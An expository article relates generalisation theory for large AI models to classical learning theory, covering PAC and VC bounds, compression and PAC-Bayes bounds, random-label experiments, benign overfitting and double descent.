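# How theories of generalisation in large AI models relate to classical generalisation theory

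## What classical generalisation theory says and what large models ask of it

In machine learning, a system generalises when it does well on data it was not trained on. Classical generalisation theory is the branch of statistics and computer science that proves theorems about this. From the 1970s on, researchers worked out how closely a rule's error on a training sample matches its expected error on new data from the same source, and how many examples a close match requires.

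Large AI models raise questions that nobody was asking then. A language model learns to continue text, and afterwards it can translate, write programs and answer questions on subjects for which its developers prepared no specific training tasks. Further training on one narrow subject sometimes changes its behaviour on many others. Researchers have proposed new explanations for this, but they disagree about how these relate to classical theory. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that several supposedly puzzling behaviours of neural networks follow from bounds that are decades old. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that classical theory cannot explain the success of general-purpose models. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an explanation, which is hard to see without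 knowing the theorems.

### A rule for choosing mangoes

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, adapt a textbook example. A shopper at the market in Groningen wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness, from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is a point in a square, and a rule for judging mangoes is a region of that square where the shopper expects them to be good. The mangoes the shopper has already eaten, each labelled good or bad, form the training sample.

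A loss measures the error of a single prediction, here 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, give the two basic definitions. The risk of a rule h, written R(h), is its expected loss on a new example. Its empirical risk, R̂(h), is its average loss on the training sample. The generalisation gap is R(h) − R̂(h). Suppose a rule misjudges 3 of the 100 mangoes in the sample but would misjudge 11 in every 100 at the stall over the long run. Its empirical risk, the only one of the three quantities the shopper can calculate, is 0.03, its risk is 0.11 and its gap is 0.08.

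If the shopper settles on a rule before tasting anything, the gap is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. But the shopper looks at the sample first and then picks the rule that did best on it, so some of that rule's success will be luck. In the extreme case, the shopper memorises the sample, using a rule that labels a point in the square good only if a tasted mango there was good, and labels every other point bad. This rule has zero empirical risk but is useless for choosing new mangoes.

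Limiting the rules that the learning method can output protects the shopper. The set of rules it can output is called its hypothesis class, which might contain every straight line across the square, with "good" on one side. Several lines may fit the sample equally well. Inductive bias is whatever leads a method to one rule rather than another that fits the training data just as well. It can be a ban (no curves) or a preference (curves only if they are needed to fit the data). Some bias is unavoidable because, according to the No Free Lunch theorems, no method beats chance across all possible problems.

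The same vocabulary applies to language models. In pre-training, the model receives text in small pieces, or tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss is high when the token that actually came next had a low probability. An optimiser then slightly changes the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, to lower the loss. Training involves millions of such steps, billions of weights and trillions of tokens, according to UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute. The hypothesis class is every function that some setting of the weights can compute. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, developers usually begin by training the model to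 imitate exemplary answers. Then they collect judgements about which of two responses is better and train the model to favour the preferred responses. Both the loss and the source of the data therefore change from one stage to the next.

Language models also differ from the mango example in that nobody has written down their inductive bias, whereas the shopper knowingly chose straight lines. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how data shape models, contrasts the small models of classical statistics, whose structure comes from statisticians, with large models that start out unorganised and acquire structure during training.

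### Counting rules

In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out how fast sample averages approach the true expectations for a whole class of rules at once. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the problem its best-known form, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A PAC guarantee has two parameters. The tolerance ε is the error the user will accept, and δ is the probability the user will accept of drawing a sample so misleading that the guarantee fails.

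The simplest theorem covers a class H with a finite number of rules, |H|. Take one rule and fix it in advance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts the chance that the rule's empirical risk on N examples misses its risk by more than ε at no more than 2e^(−2Nε²). The chance that at least one rule in the class misses by that much is at most |H| times as large. Set this product equal to δ and solve for N (the logarithms are natural ones):

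N ≥ (log(2|H|) + log(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has an empirical risk within ε of its risk. This is called uniform convergence. Because it holds for all the rules at once, it holds for whichever one the learner picks after looking at the data. This removes the problem of picking a rule that did well on the data only by luck.

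Suppose the shopper considers only rules of the form "good if the colour lies between a and b and the softness between c and d", with each limit given to two decimal places. There are at most 101⁴ such rules, about 104 million. For a gap of no more than 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 4,430 mangoes. Giving the limits to three decimal places makes the class nearly ten thousand times as large but raises the requirement only to about 6,265, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of the class size. Narrowing the gap has a much larger effect. With two-decimal limits, halving it to 0.025 quadruples the requirement to about 17,700.

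The bound is tighter if some rule in the class is never wrong and the shopper picks a rule that makes no mistakes on the sample. The probability that a rule with true error ε makes no mistakes on N independent examples is at most e^(−εN). The same counting argument then bounds the risk by (log|H| + log(1/δ))/N, which is about half a per cent for the 4,430 mangoes.

The class of all straight lines is infinite, so counting its rules does not work. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different ways the class can label a given set of points. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible assignment of "good" and "bad" to those points. The VC dimension of the class, named after their initials, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Straight lines can label three points in the square in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie in a row, but they cannot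 label any four points in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. With d features instead of two, the VC dimension is d + 1.

The VC dimension differs from the number of adjustable parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of sine curves whose only parameter is frequency. A high enough frequency can match any labelling of suitably placed points, so this family has an infinite VC dimension.

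The VC dimension is useful because it marks a sharp change in how the number of achievable labellings grows. That number can double with every new point until the sample reaches the VC dimension, after which it grows only polynomially. On 100 mangoes there are about 10³⁰ conceivable labellings, and straight lines can achieve at most 166,751 of them. To treat an infinite class like a finite one, the proof uses an imagined second sample of the same size as a stand-in for the unknown source, then applies the counting argument to the labellings of the two samples together.

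In 1989 Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth turned this into a sample size that is still the standard reference. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state it as follows. Let the class have VC dimension d, and let the true labels come from some rule in the class. There is a constant C such that, with at least

m ≥ (C·d/ε) · log(1/(δε))

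independent examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ: every rule in the class that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new ones. Blumer and his co-authors also proved a converse. If the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is enough for a guarantee of this kind. An "agnostic" version drops the condition that the labels come from the class. It promises only a rule nearly as good as the best one available, and it needs more data, with ε² in the denominator where the formula above has ε.

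These guarantees hold for any data distribution and any true rule in the class, so they have to cover the hardest problem the class could face. The essay *VC Theory Overview* points out that if an adversary may choose both the true rule and the distribution of inputs, a method's inductive bias makes no difference, and any method that fits the sample does about as well as any other. Bartlett and colleagues collect known results showing that the VC dimension of a network with the most common kind of unit grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers. When a network has more weights than examples, the bound is therefore vacuous, meaning that random guessing would satisfy it.

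Rademacher complexity, a later refinement, uses typical samples from the actual data source instead of the worst set of points. It measures how well the best-matching rule in the class correlates with random plus or minus signs attached to the examples. This helps when the class cannot fit noise, but experiments with random labels have shown that large networks can, so for them the measure is as uninformative as the VC dimension.

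### Too simple and too flexible

A small gap is useful only if the empirical risk is small too. Suppose good mangoes are those of middling colour and middling softness. No straight line separates the middle of a square from the rest, so every rule in the class does badly on the sample and just as badly on new mangoes, which is called underfitting. In overfitting, the rule does well on the sample but badly on new mangoes.

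The excess of a learned rule's risk over the lowest risk any rule could reach is the sum of approximation error and estimation error. Approximation error is the gap between that lowest risk and the risk of the best rule in the class. Estimation error is the gap between the risk of the best rule in the class and the risk of the rule the method found. A richer class tends to reduce approximation error and raise the classical bounds on estimation error. For squared loss, statisticians make a related distinction between bias and variance, both defined by imagining the method fitted to many fresh samples. Bias, which is unrelated to inductive bias, measures how far the average of the fitted rules lies from the truth, and variance measures how much the fitted rules differ from one another. Rigid methods have high bias and low variance, while flexible methods have low bias and high variance. This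 is why textbooks show a U-shaped curve, in which error on new data first falls and then rises as the model becomes more flexible, and why they warn against models that fit their training data perfectly.

The textbook curve is less well established than the VC theorems. This matters for large models because a network that fits its data perfectly and still predicts well contradicts the curve but not the theorems. The split of error into bias and variance is a mathematical identity, but nobody has proved in general that one must rise as the other falls, although this expectation is well supported in many settings. Wilson calls "trade-off" a misnomer and points to methods that keep both low, such as averaging many models. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a worst-case guarantee of good generalisation requires a simple class, but a method may generalise well without such a guarantee.

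Classical theory also helps more with overfitting than with the opposite danger, choosing a class that contains no good rule. Anyone worried about overfitting can choose a small class and rely on a theorem. But as Ebtekar and colleagues observe, learning theory does not tell them which of the countless small classes contains a good rule for the problem. They have to choose based on what they know, or are willing to assume, about mangoes.

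Vapnik and Chervonenkis offered a partial remedy in the 1970s. Their method uses a sequence of classes, such as boundaries of degree one, two, three and so on, each with its own bound. It selects the rule that minimises the empirical risk plus a penalty for the complexity of the rule's class. The user no longer has to commit to one class in advance, and the guarantee is stronger if a simple class turns out to be enough.

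### Weighing rules

One can take this idea further and give every single rule its own penalty. The result is the countable-hypothesis bound, so called because it applies to any class whose members one could number off in a list, even an endless one. Wilson puts it at the centre of his case. Before seeing the data, distribute a total weight of 1 over the rules, and write P(h) for the weight of rule h. Let the loss lie in a range of width Δ, and let there be n independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule h in the class,

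R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/2n)

In the short proof, each rule h has an allowance for failure of δ·P(h), whereas the finite-class argument gave every rule the same allowance. A rule with more weight has a tighter bound, but that bound may fail with higher probability. The weights sum to at most 1, so the allowances sum to at most δ. If all the weights are equal, P(h) is 1/|H| and the result is a one-sided form of the finite-class bound.

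The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. It depends instead on how much weight the chosen rule had before the data came in. The bound is valid even if the weights don't reflect anything true about the world, but a poor choice of weights makes it loose.

Weights can be based on the number of bits needed to describe each rule, using a code in which no rule's description is the beginning of another's. A rule h with a b-bit description gets weight P(h) = 2^(−b), so log 1/P(h) is about 0.69b. Shorter descriptions give tighter bounds, which is why they are also called compression bounds. In practice, as Wilson explains, one can train a network by any method, compress it, and use the file size as b, with a small correction because one ordinary file can be the beginning of another.

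Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that Δ = 1, with n = 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05. For a rule with a 1,000-bit description, the numerator is 693 + 3 and the denominator is 200,000, and the square root of their ratio is about 0.06. If this rule misjudges 2 per cent of the sample, then with 95 per cent confidence it misjudges no more than about 8 per cent of new cases. For a rule that needs 10 million bits, which is tiny for a modern network, the same formula gives about 5.9. The bound is still true but vacuous, because the loss can never exceed 1.

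For a yes-or-no problem and a rule with no training errors, the bound exceeds 0.5, the error rate of coin tossing, once the rule's description is longer than about 72,000 bits, or nine kilobytes. This is a little under three quarters of a bit per example, which makes sense because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. A rule that fits perfectly and is far shorter than the list of labels must have found a pattern, but a rule longer than the list could have stored the labels instead.

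PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced at the end of the 1990s, extend this from single rules to distributions over rules. The user again fixes a prior distribution P in advance. After seeing the data, the user may choose any other distribution Q, and the guarantee covers the average risk of a rule drawn at random from Q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q has moved from P, replaces log 1/P(h). This helps when many rules fit the data about equally well. Suppose that P spreads its weight evenly over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules and that 2⁹⁰⁰ of them do so. Specifying one of these rules takes 1,000 bits, but specifying only the group takes 100, which reduces the gap in the example above from 0.06 to about 0.02. Networks often have very many settings of the weights that do equally well, so the reduction can be large. Zhao describes the divergence term as the penalty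 for letting the posterior Q depend on the sample, which the prior P may not do.

These bounds establish that if a rule fits many examples and is short in a code that nobody tailored to those examples, its gap is probably small. Whether such a rule exists depends on the problem. The bounds don't prove that simple rules are more likely to be true, because "short" always means short in some code, and a different code, also fixed in advance, would make other rules short. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can redescribe any prior as a preference for simplicity in this way.

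### What every result takes for granted

All these theorems share four conditions. The examples are independent. The same loss, fixed in advance, applies in both training and use. New cases come from the same source as the training sample. The quantity they control is an average over cases.

These conditions are reasonable at a market stall, but they all fit a language model less well, some more so than others. Successive tokens in a text are dependent, which is perhaps the least of the difficulties, since mathematicians have versions of the bounds that allow for dependence. The assumption of a single loss is more of a problem. Developers use one loss in pre-training and another in preference training, and users then judge the model by whether its answers are true or useful, which neither loss measures directly.

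The condition on the source matters most for the questions people now ask. Aaronson and colleagues credit the theory of the 1980s with notable success in explaining generalisation within a single distribution, and compare its central assumption to examining students only on the types of problem they covered in class. The theorems require that a case which was rare in training is equally rare in use, though nobody needs to know what the distribution is. When a user asks a model about a legal system or a programming tool that appeared after its training, this condition is broken and the bound does not apply.

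The restriction to averages is easier to overlook because the theory is so pessimistic in other respects. Its guarantees hold for the worst source and the worst true rule, but only on average over the inputs. A risk of 0.001 means one failure in a thousand, without indicating which input fails or how bad the failure is. That hardly matters for sorting fruit, but UK AISI is concerned with uses such as medicine and automated research, where a single error could do serious harm. It also points out that an average offers little assurance when an attacker can steer a system into the rare cases where it fails.

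In the institute's statement of the open problem, training data determine a model's behaviour on only a narrow slice of possible inputs. Infinitely many functions agree with the data on that slice and differ elsewhere. Which of them a model computes depends on its inductive biases, which come from the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and even how developers split text into tokens. The agenda treats these biases as the main thing to understand, whereas in the worst-case theorems of the 1980s, inductive bias beyond the choice of class made no difference.

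### Two meanings of "emergent"

Writers on large models use "emergent" in two quite different senses. One describes how success at a task changes with model scale. In the informal usage that Zhao reports, an ability is emergent if models appear unable to perform a task below some scale and then suddenly succeed above it. Whether an ability counts as emergent in this sense therefore also depends on how the experimenter scores success.

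At other times the word means that a model behaves in some consistent way on tasks or inputs that its training did not directly cover and its makers did not plan for. Emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, is named for this breadth, and the name would still fit if the behaviour appeared gradually. An ability can also appear abruptly without being emergent in this sense. For example, a model might suddenly, at a time its makers did not plan, go from failing to succeeding at the arithmetic they trained it to do.

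Emergent generalisation concerns how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training distribution. The classical bounds do not cover such behaviour, since they assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. They do apply to a sudden gain on a task from the training distribution, because that gain is a change in risk and the bounds apply to risk at every model size, even if they do not predict the jump.

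### Three things that agreement can mean

Saying that a new account of large models "agrees with classical theory" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument in the literature comes from conflating them.

The weakest relation a new account can have to the classical theory is compatibility, which means that it contradicts no classical theorem whose assumptions hold in the case at hand. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss networks that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well, and observe that this could not be inconsistent with the theory, because the theory is a body of mathematics. Such cases do not meet the conditions of its theorems. Compatibility still rules out some accounts. For example, an account on which 1,000-bit rules trained on 100,000 independent examples typically show generalisation gaps of 0.3 would be wrong, and no experiment would be needed to show it.

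Recovering the classical theory is a stronger condition than being compatible with it. A new account recovers the classical theory if it yields a classical result when applied to the simple setting for which that result was proved. The older theory already contains examples of recovery. The countable-hypothesis bound with equal weights gives the bound for finite classes, and a PAC-Bayes bound for a distribution concentrated on a single rule gives something close to the countable-hypothesis bound. An account can be compatible without recovering anything. For example, a description of how certain circuits form inside language models may be correct but have no bearing on straight lines in a square of mangoes.

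Classical theory is sufficient for a question about a large model if it answers that question by itself. Ebtekar and colleagues adopt a list from earlier work of three practical roles for a theory of generalisation: to guarantee a low risk, to guarantee a small gap, and to guide the choice of model. A theory might be sufficient to guarantee a small gap but of little help in choosing a model. Wilson writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". This does not contradict Aaronson and colleagues, who call the classical theorems powerless, because they are writing about inputs from a new source. Wilson has in mind particular phenomena, such as the good predictions of networks with more weights than examples, and he grants that other features of deep learning remain distinctive and poorly understood.

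A verdict on one of the three settles little about the others. An account may be compatible with classical theory and recover every classical bound, even though those bounds are insufficient for the question that prompted the account. A theorem that is insufficient for that question may still be true, but about something else. How do the newer accounts of large models fare on each of the three? Where classical theory is insufficient, what would a theory have to add to predict how a model will behave on inputs that its training never covered?

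## Networks that can fit noise: what failed in the older theory and what survived

A network with more weights than training examples has room to memorise all of them. Conventional wisdom once held that the networks' design, or the techniques developers use against overfitting, prevented this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this belief in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random. They then trained the same networks on the true and random labels, using the same settings for both. Because the random labels had no relation to the photographs, a network could fit them only by memorising them.

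It hardly slowed down. The table gives percentage error rates for runs without explicit measures against overfitting. All four networks reached zero training error on the true labels.

| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 14.25 | 0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
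| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 47.61 | 0 | 89.52 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels (guessing gives an error of 90 per cent). The networks could also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

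The usual measures against overfitting did not explain the difference. These measures include weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off units at random during training) and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images). When the network was trained on ImageNet with its true labels, removing all three lowered test accuracy from 77.8 to 59.8 per cent, still far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing. Even with dropout and weight decay, the network learned 91 per cent of the random labels.

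### Why the bounds become vacuous

Rademacher complexity is almost a description of this experiment. For a class H of rules that answer +1 or −1, and a sample x₁, …, xₙ, it is

Rad(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin and E averages over the tosses. Suppose that some setting of the weights matches any pattern of tosses. Then every product σᵢh(xᵢ) can be made equal to 1, the maximum is 1 for every pattern, and so is the average. The standard bound is R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Rad(H), plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. With no training errors, it limits the risk to 0 + 1 or a little more, which is true of any rule whatever.

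The VC dimension bound is also vacuous for a class of networks that can produce every labelling of the 50,000 images, because the VC dimension of that class is at least 50,000. An experiment can only try a few labellings, but Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n points described by d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, and every network in the table has more than ten times as many.

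A sharper proof would not help. By the same formula, a two-layer network with 202,352 weights can label every image in the training sample correctly and every image in a second sample of the same size incorrectly. A guarantee that covers every rule in the class must therefore allow for rules that fit the training sample perfectly and fail on new images.

The small Inception network had the same architecture, optimiser and images in both runs, yet its test error was 14 per cent in one and 90 per cent in the other. Any quantity that does not depend on the labels has the same value for both runs, so it cannot explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used this argument to rule out uniform stability as well, a classical measure of how much a learning method's output can change when one training example is swapped for another.

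### Counting only the rules that training finds

Gradient training presumably never reaches most of the bad rules, so an obvious repair is to remove them from the class and apply uniform convergence to the rest. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, shrank the class as far as possible, keeping only the rules that the learning method outputs on typical samples. They built a case in which every one of those rules predicts well but the bound is still almost vacuous.

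The learner in their example is a linear classifier with m training examples. Each label y is +1 or −1. Each input has a short part that carries the signal, x₁ = 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and a very long part x₂ of pure Gaussian noise, with D coordinates of variance 32/D each. One step of gradient descent from zero weights gives the signal part the weights w₁ = 2m·u and the noise part the weights w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

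The classifier's score for an input is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and its sign is the predicted label. On a new example, the signal contributes 4y. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 32√(m/D), or 0.32 if D is ten thousand times m, so the prediction is almost always right. On a training example, w₂ contains that example's own noise, which adds about 32y and brings the score to about 36y. If the sign of the noise is reversed in every training example and everything else stays the same, the score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets all of these examples wrong.

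Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed sample is as probable as the original. On every typical sample, uniform convergence requires each rule's empirical risk to be close to its true risk, even if the rule was learned from a different sample. It can exclude a small fraction of samples as untypical, but it must exclude the same ones for every rule, so many reversed samples remain. On each of these, the rule learned from the original sample has an empirical risk of 1, although its true risk is near 0, so even the tightest possible uniform convergence bound is close to 1.

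Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. They moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all of these moved points, although its error on new points fell as the training set grew. They conjecture that training finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points, which rarely affect new points.

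The result covers only two-sided bounds, which control the difference between risk and empirical risk in both directions, as existing techniques do. It leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit penalties such as weight decay. It is also consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability in classification. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that, even given this theorem, uniform convergence can fail to explain how one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

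### A linear model with more features than examples

Linear regression shows how a rule can fit noise and still predict well. Put n examples with p features each into the rows of a matrix X and their n target values into a vector y. Fitting the data perfectly, or interpolating it, means finding coefficients θ with Xθ = y. When p is larger than n there are usually infinitely many solutions, and the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared coefficients) is

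θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

For a single training example with features 3 and 1 and target 10, the coefficients (0, 10) and (10/3, 0) both fit, but the formula gives (3, 1), the shortest vector that fits. Gradient descent started from zero also finds this solution, even though the loss doesn't penalise large norms. Each step adds a multiple of some training example, so θ always has the form Xᵀα, and only one vector of that form fits the data. A preference that comes from the training procedure rather than from the loss is called implicit regularisation.

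How well the shortest solution predicts depends first on the number of features. Suppose the p features are independent Gaussian variables of variance 1, and the targets of the n examples contain noise of variance σ². The noise then adds σ²p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error when p is less than n − 1, and σ²n/(p − n − 1) when p is greater than n + 1. With 100 examples, the added error is about σ² at 50 features, 10σ² at 90 and 98σ² at 98. It then falls to 11σ² at 110 features, σ² at 200 and 0.11σ² at 1,000. This rise and second fall is double descent in its simplest form. At p = n, the interpolation threshold, only one solution fits the data exactly, and it usually needs very large coefficients to reproduce the noise. With more features, many solutions fit, and the shortest can reproduce the noise with smaller coefficients.

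But 1,000 equally important features would be a poor choice here, because the shortest solution spreads the signal as thinly as the noise and recovers, on average, only n/p, or a tenth, of each true coefficient. Overfitting can be harmless only if the data vary a lot in a few directions, which carry the signal, and a little in a great many others, which absorb the noise.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this into exact conditions. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the data covariance, that is, the variances of the data along their principal directions. For the directions after the k-th, define two "effective ranks":

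r_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}  and  R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these all have the same variance, and are smaller if a few dominate. Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where b is a constant greater than 1. Directions up to k\* count as important and the rest as places to hide noise. If k\* is small compared with n, then, up to constant factors, the noise adds

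σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

to the expected squared error. Overfitting is benign if three ratios tend to zero as the sample grows: r₀/n, which keeps the signal from being distorted, k\*/n and n/R_{k\*}.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and 100,000 directions of variance 0.0001. Then r₀ is 20, k\* is 10 (for any b up to 100) and R_{k\*} is 100,000. The three ratios are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so the model can reproduce every noisy target exactly with little excess error. With only 1,000 minor directions instead of 100,000, no k meets the condition, and the average excess error stays above a fixed fraction of σ².

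These conditions are hard to meet in an infinite-dimensional space with a fixed covariance, where eigenvalues that fall like 1/(k^α · log^β(k + 1)) allow benign overfitting only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. They are much easier to meet in a finite-dimensional space whose dimension grows faster than the sample size. The theorem covers linear rules and squared loss, and it makes assumptions about the data distribution that the VC theorems do not need.

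In their 2021 survey, Bartlett and colleagues describe the fitted rule in such cases as the sum of a simple part, which predicts, and a "spiky" part, which reproduces the noise and has little other effect. Nagarajan and Kolter's classifier has the same structure. Classical uniform convergence still applies to the simple part, and it can apply to the whole rule if it is restricted to a smaller set of rules. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) considers only rules of limited norm that fit the training sample perfectly, and derives conditions under which the error of the minimum-norm solution approaches the best possible.

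### The same curve in networks

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named double descent and looked for it in several kinds of model. One was a two-layer network whose first layer they left at random values, which makes it a linear model in its random features. They trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits. At the threshold of 10,000 features it was useless for classification, but with many more features its error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the threshold. The norm of the coefficients also peaked at the threshold and then fell. Ensembles of decision trees produced a similar curve, as did a network with both layers trained on 4,000 digits, whose threshold was near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units.

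*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) extended the finding to deep convolutional networks and to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It defines the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples the procedure can fit with almost no error. In the experiments, test error peaked where this number was close to the size of the training set. Widening a network or training it for longer can bring it to that point, and test error sometimes fell, rose and fell again within a single training run. More data moves the peak towards larger models, so it can make models of some sizes worse, as happened with some of the translation models when the training set grew from 4,000 sentences to 18,000.

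Label noise made all these effects stronger. Without it, a family of deep convolutional networks still showed a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, but only a plateau on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues call their general hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to set the threshold for "almost no error" or the width of the critical region.

Later work has made double descent look less fundamental. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early remove it. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures how complex a network's learned function is on test inputs, and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. If so, their improvement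 past the threshold is compatible with a U-shaped curve of error against complexity. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) confirms double descent for models with fixed features, such as linear regression, but finds that the second descent in the two-layer network trained on handwritten digits was probably an artefact of a change in how the experimenters set the initial weights.

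### Wilson's case for the older theory

Wilson accepts these experimental results but denies that they distinguish neural networks from other models. He notes that physicists had described double descent by 1989, and he reproduces each supposed anomaly in a model that statisticians have long understood.

His running example is a polynomial, f(x) = Σ wⱼxʲ, fitted by minimising its misfit to the data plus the penalty

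Σ γʲwⱼ²  with γ > 1

The penalty grows with the order of the term. If γ is 2, a coefficient on x¹⁰ is penalised 512 times as heavily as an equal coefficient on x. A 150th-order polynomial with this penalty can still pass through every point of a set of pure noise, but if the data lie near a simple curve, fitting them with high-order terms would incur a large penalty, so the coefficients on those terms stay small. In a comparison over three target functions and a range of sample sizes, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both a quadratic and a 15th-order polynomial without it.

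Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias. Restricting the model to quadratics would be a hard bias, because it rules out every other curve. Unlike the countable-hypothesis and PAC-Bayes bounds, VC theory and Rademacher complexity encourage hard biases, since they penalise the size of the hypothesis class.

Wilson runs the random-label experiment with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is updated on data and often amounts to a linear model with infinitely many features. The process fits CIFAR-10 with no training errors even when some labels are altered, and its test accuracy declines gradually as the share of altered labels grows, much as Zhang and colleagues saw in networks. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability the process assigns to the training labels before it is fitted to them, also declines. It corresponds directly to a PAC-Bayes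 bound, so the bound gets worse as the labels get noisier. The bound can therefore distinguish natural labels from random ones, as Zhang and colleagues had asked of a measure.

The bounds can also be fairly tight. Wilson cites one that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Researchers have since computed similar bounds for language models.

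*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) explains double descent by replacing the number of weights with an effective dimensionality, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α). Each λᵢ measures how sharply the training loss curves in one direction around the solution, and the constant α sets what counts as sharp. The sum is roughly the number of directions that the data determine. As models grow, it rises up to the interpolation threshold and then falls along with the test error, because larger models fit the same data with fewer sharply determined directions and so allow more compression.

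Wilson grants that deep learning is different in other ways. A Gaussian process normally compares inputs by a fixed standard of similarity, whereas a network learns one. For example, two photographs of faces turned to the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle learns to represent them alike. Transformers also work across many kinds of data and can learn a new task from examples in their input without changing their weights. Networks trained from different starting points are also joined by paths of weights along which the training loss stays close to zero, a property called mode connectivity. Wilson considers none of these properties entirely exclusive to networks.

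He is right that networks are not the only models that can overfit without harm, and his opponents had partly said so. Zhang and colleagues themselves reported that a linear method with no regularisation fitted 60,000 handwritten digits exactly and had a test error of only 1.2 per cent. They concluded that linear models were puzzling too.

### Why training finds a compressible rule

The bounds guarantee a low risk for a trained network that fits its data and has a short description, but they don't explain how training arrives at such a network. This gap is the harder test for Wilson's argument. Fitting the polynomial produces a simple curve because Wilson wrote the penalty into the loss. The networks in the table above had no such penalty, so something else must have led training to compressible solutions.

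If compression changes some of the network's answers, the bound applies to the compressed network, not the original. Nagarajan and Kolter note that setting all the noise weights in their linear example to zero would give an excellent bound, but for a different classifier. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds for the original classifier are also nearly vacuous.

Wilson explains why training finds simple rules in terms of volume. He argues that in a large network, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise vastly outnumber those that fit the data but do not generalise, so almost any search will end at a good one. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the whole training set did nearly as well as the usual stochastic kind, which uses small random batches. In another experiment, researchers drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss, and the resulting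 networks generalised competitively. This is good evidence that the particular biases of stochastic optimisers are unnecessary for what Wilson calls "respectable" generalisation. But guessing weights is practical only for small problems, and he agrees that an optimiser's biases can improve results. He says it is an open question why larger networks should favour compressible solutions more strongly.

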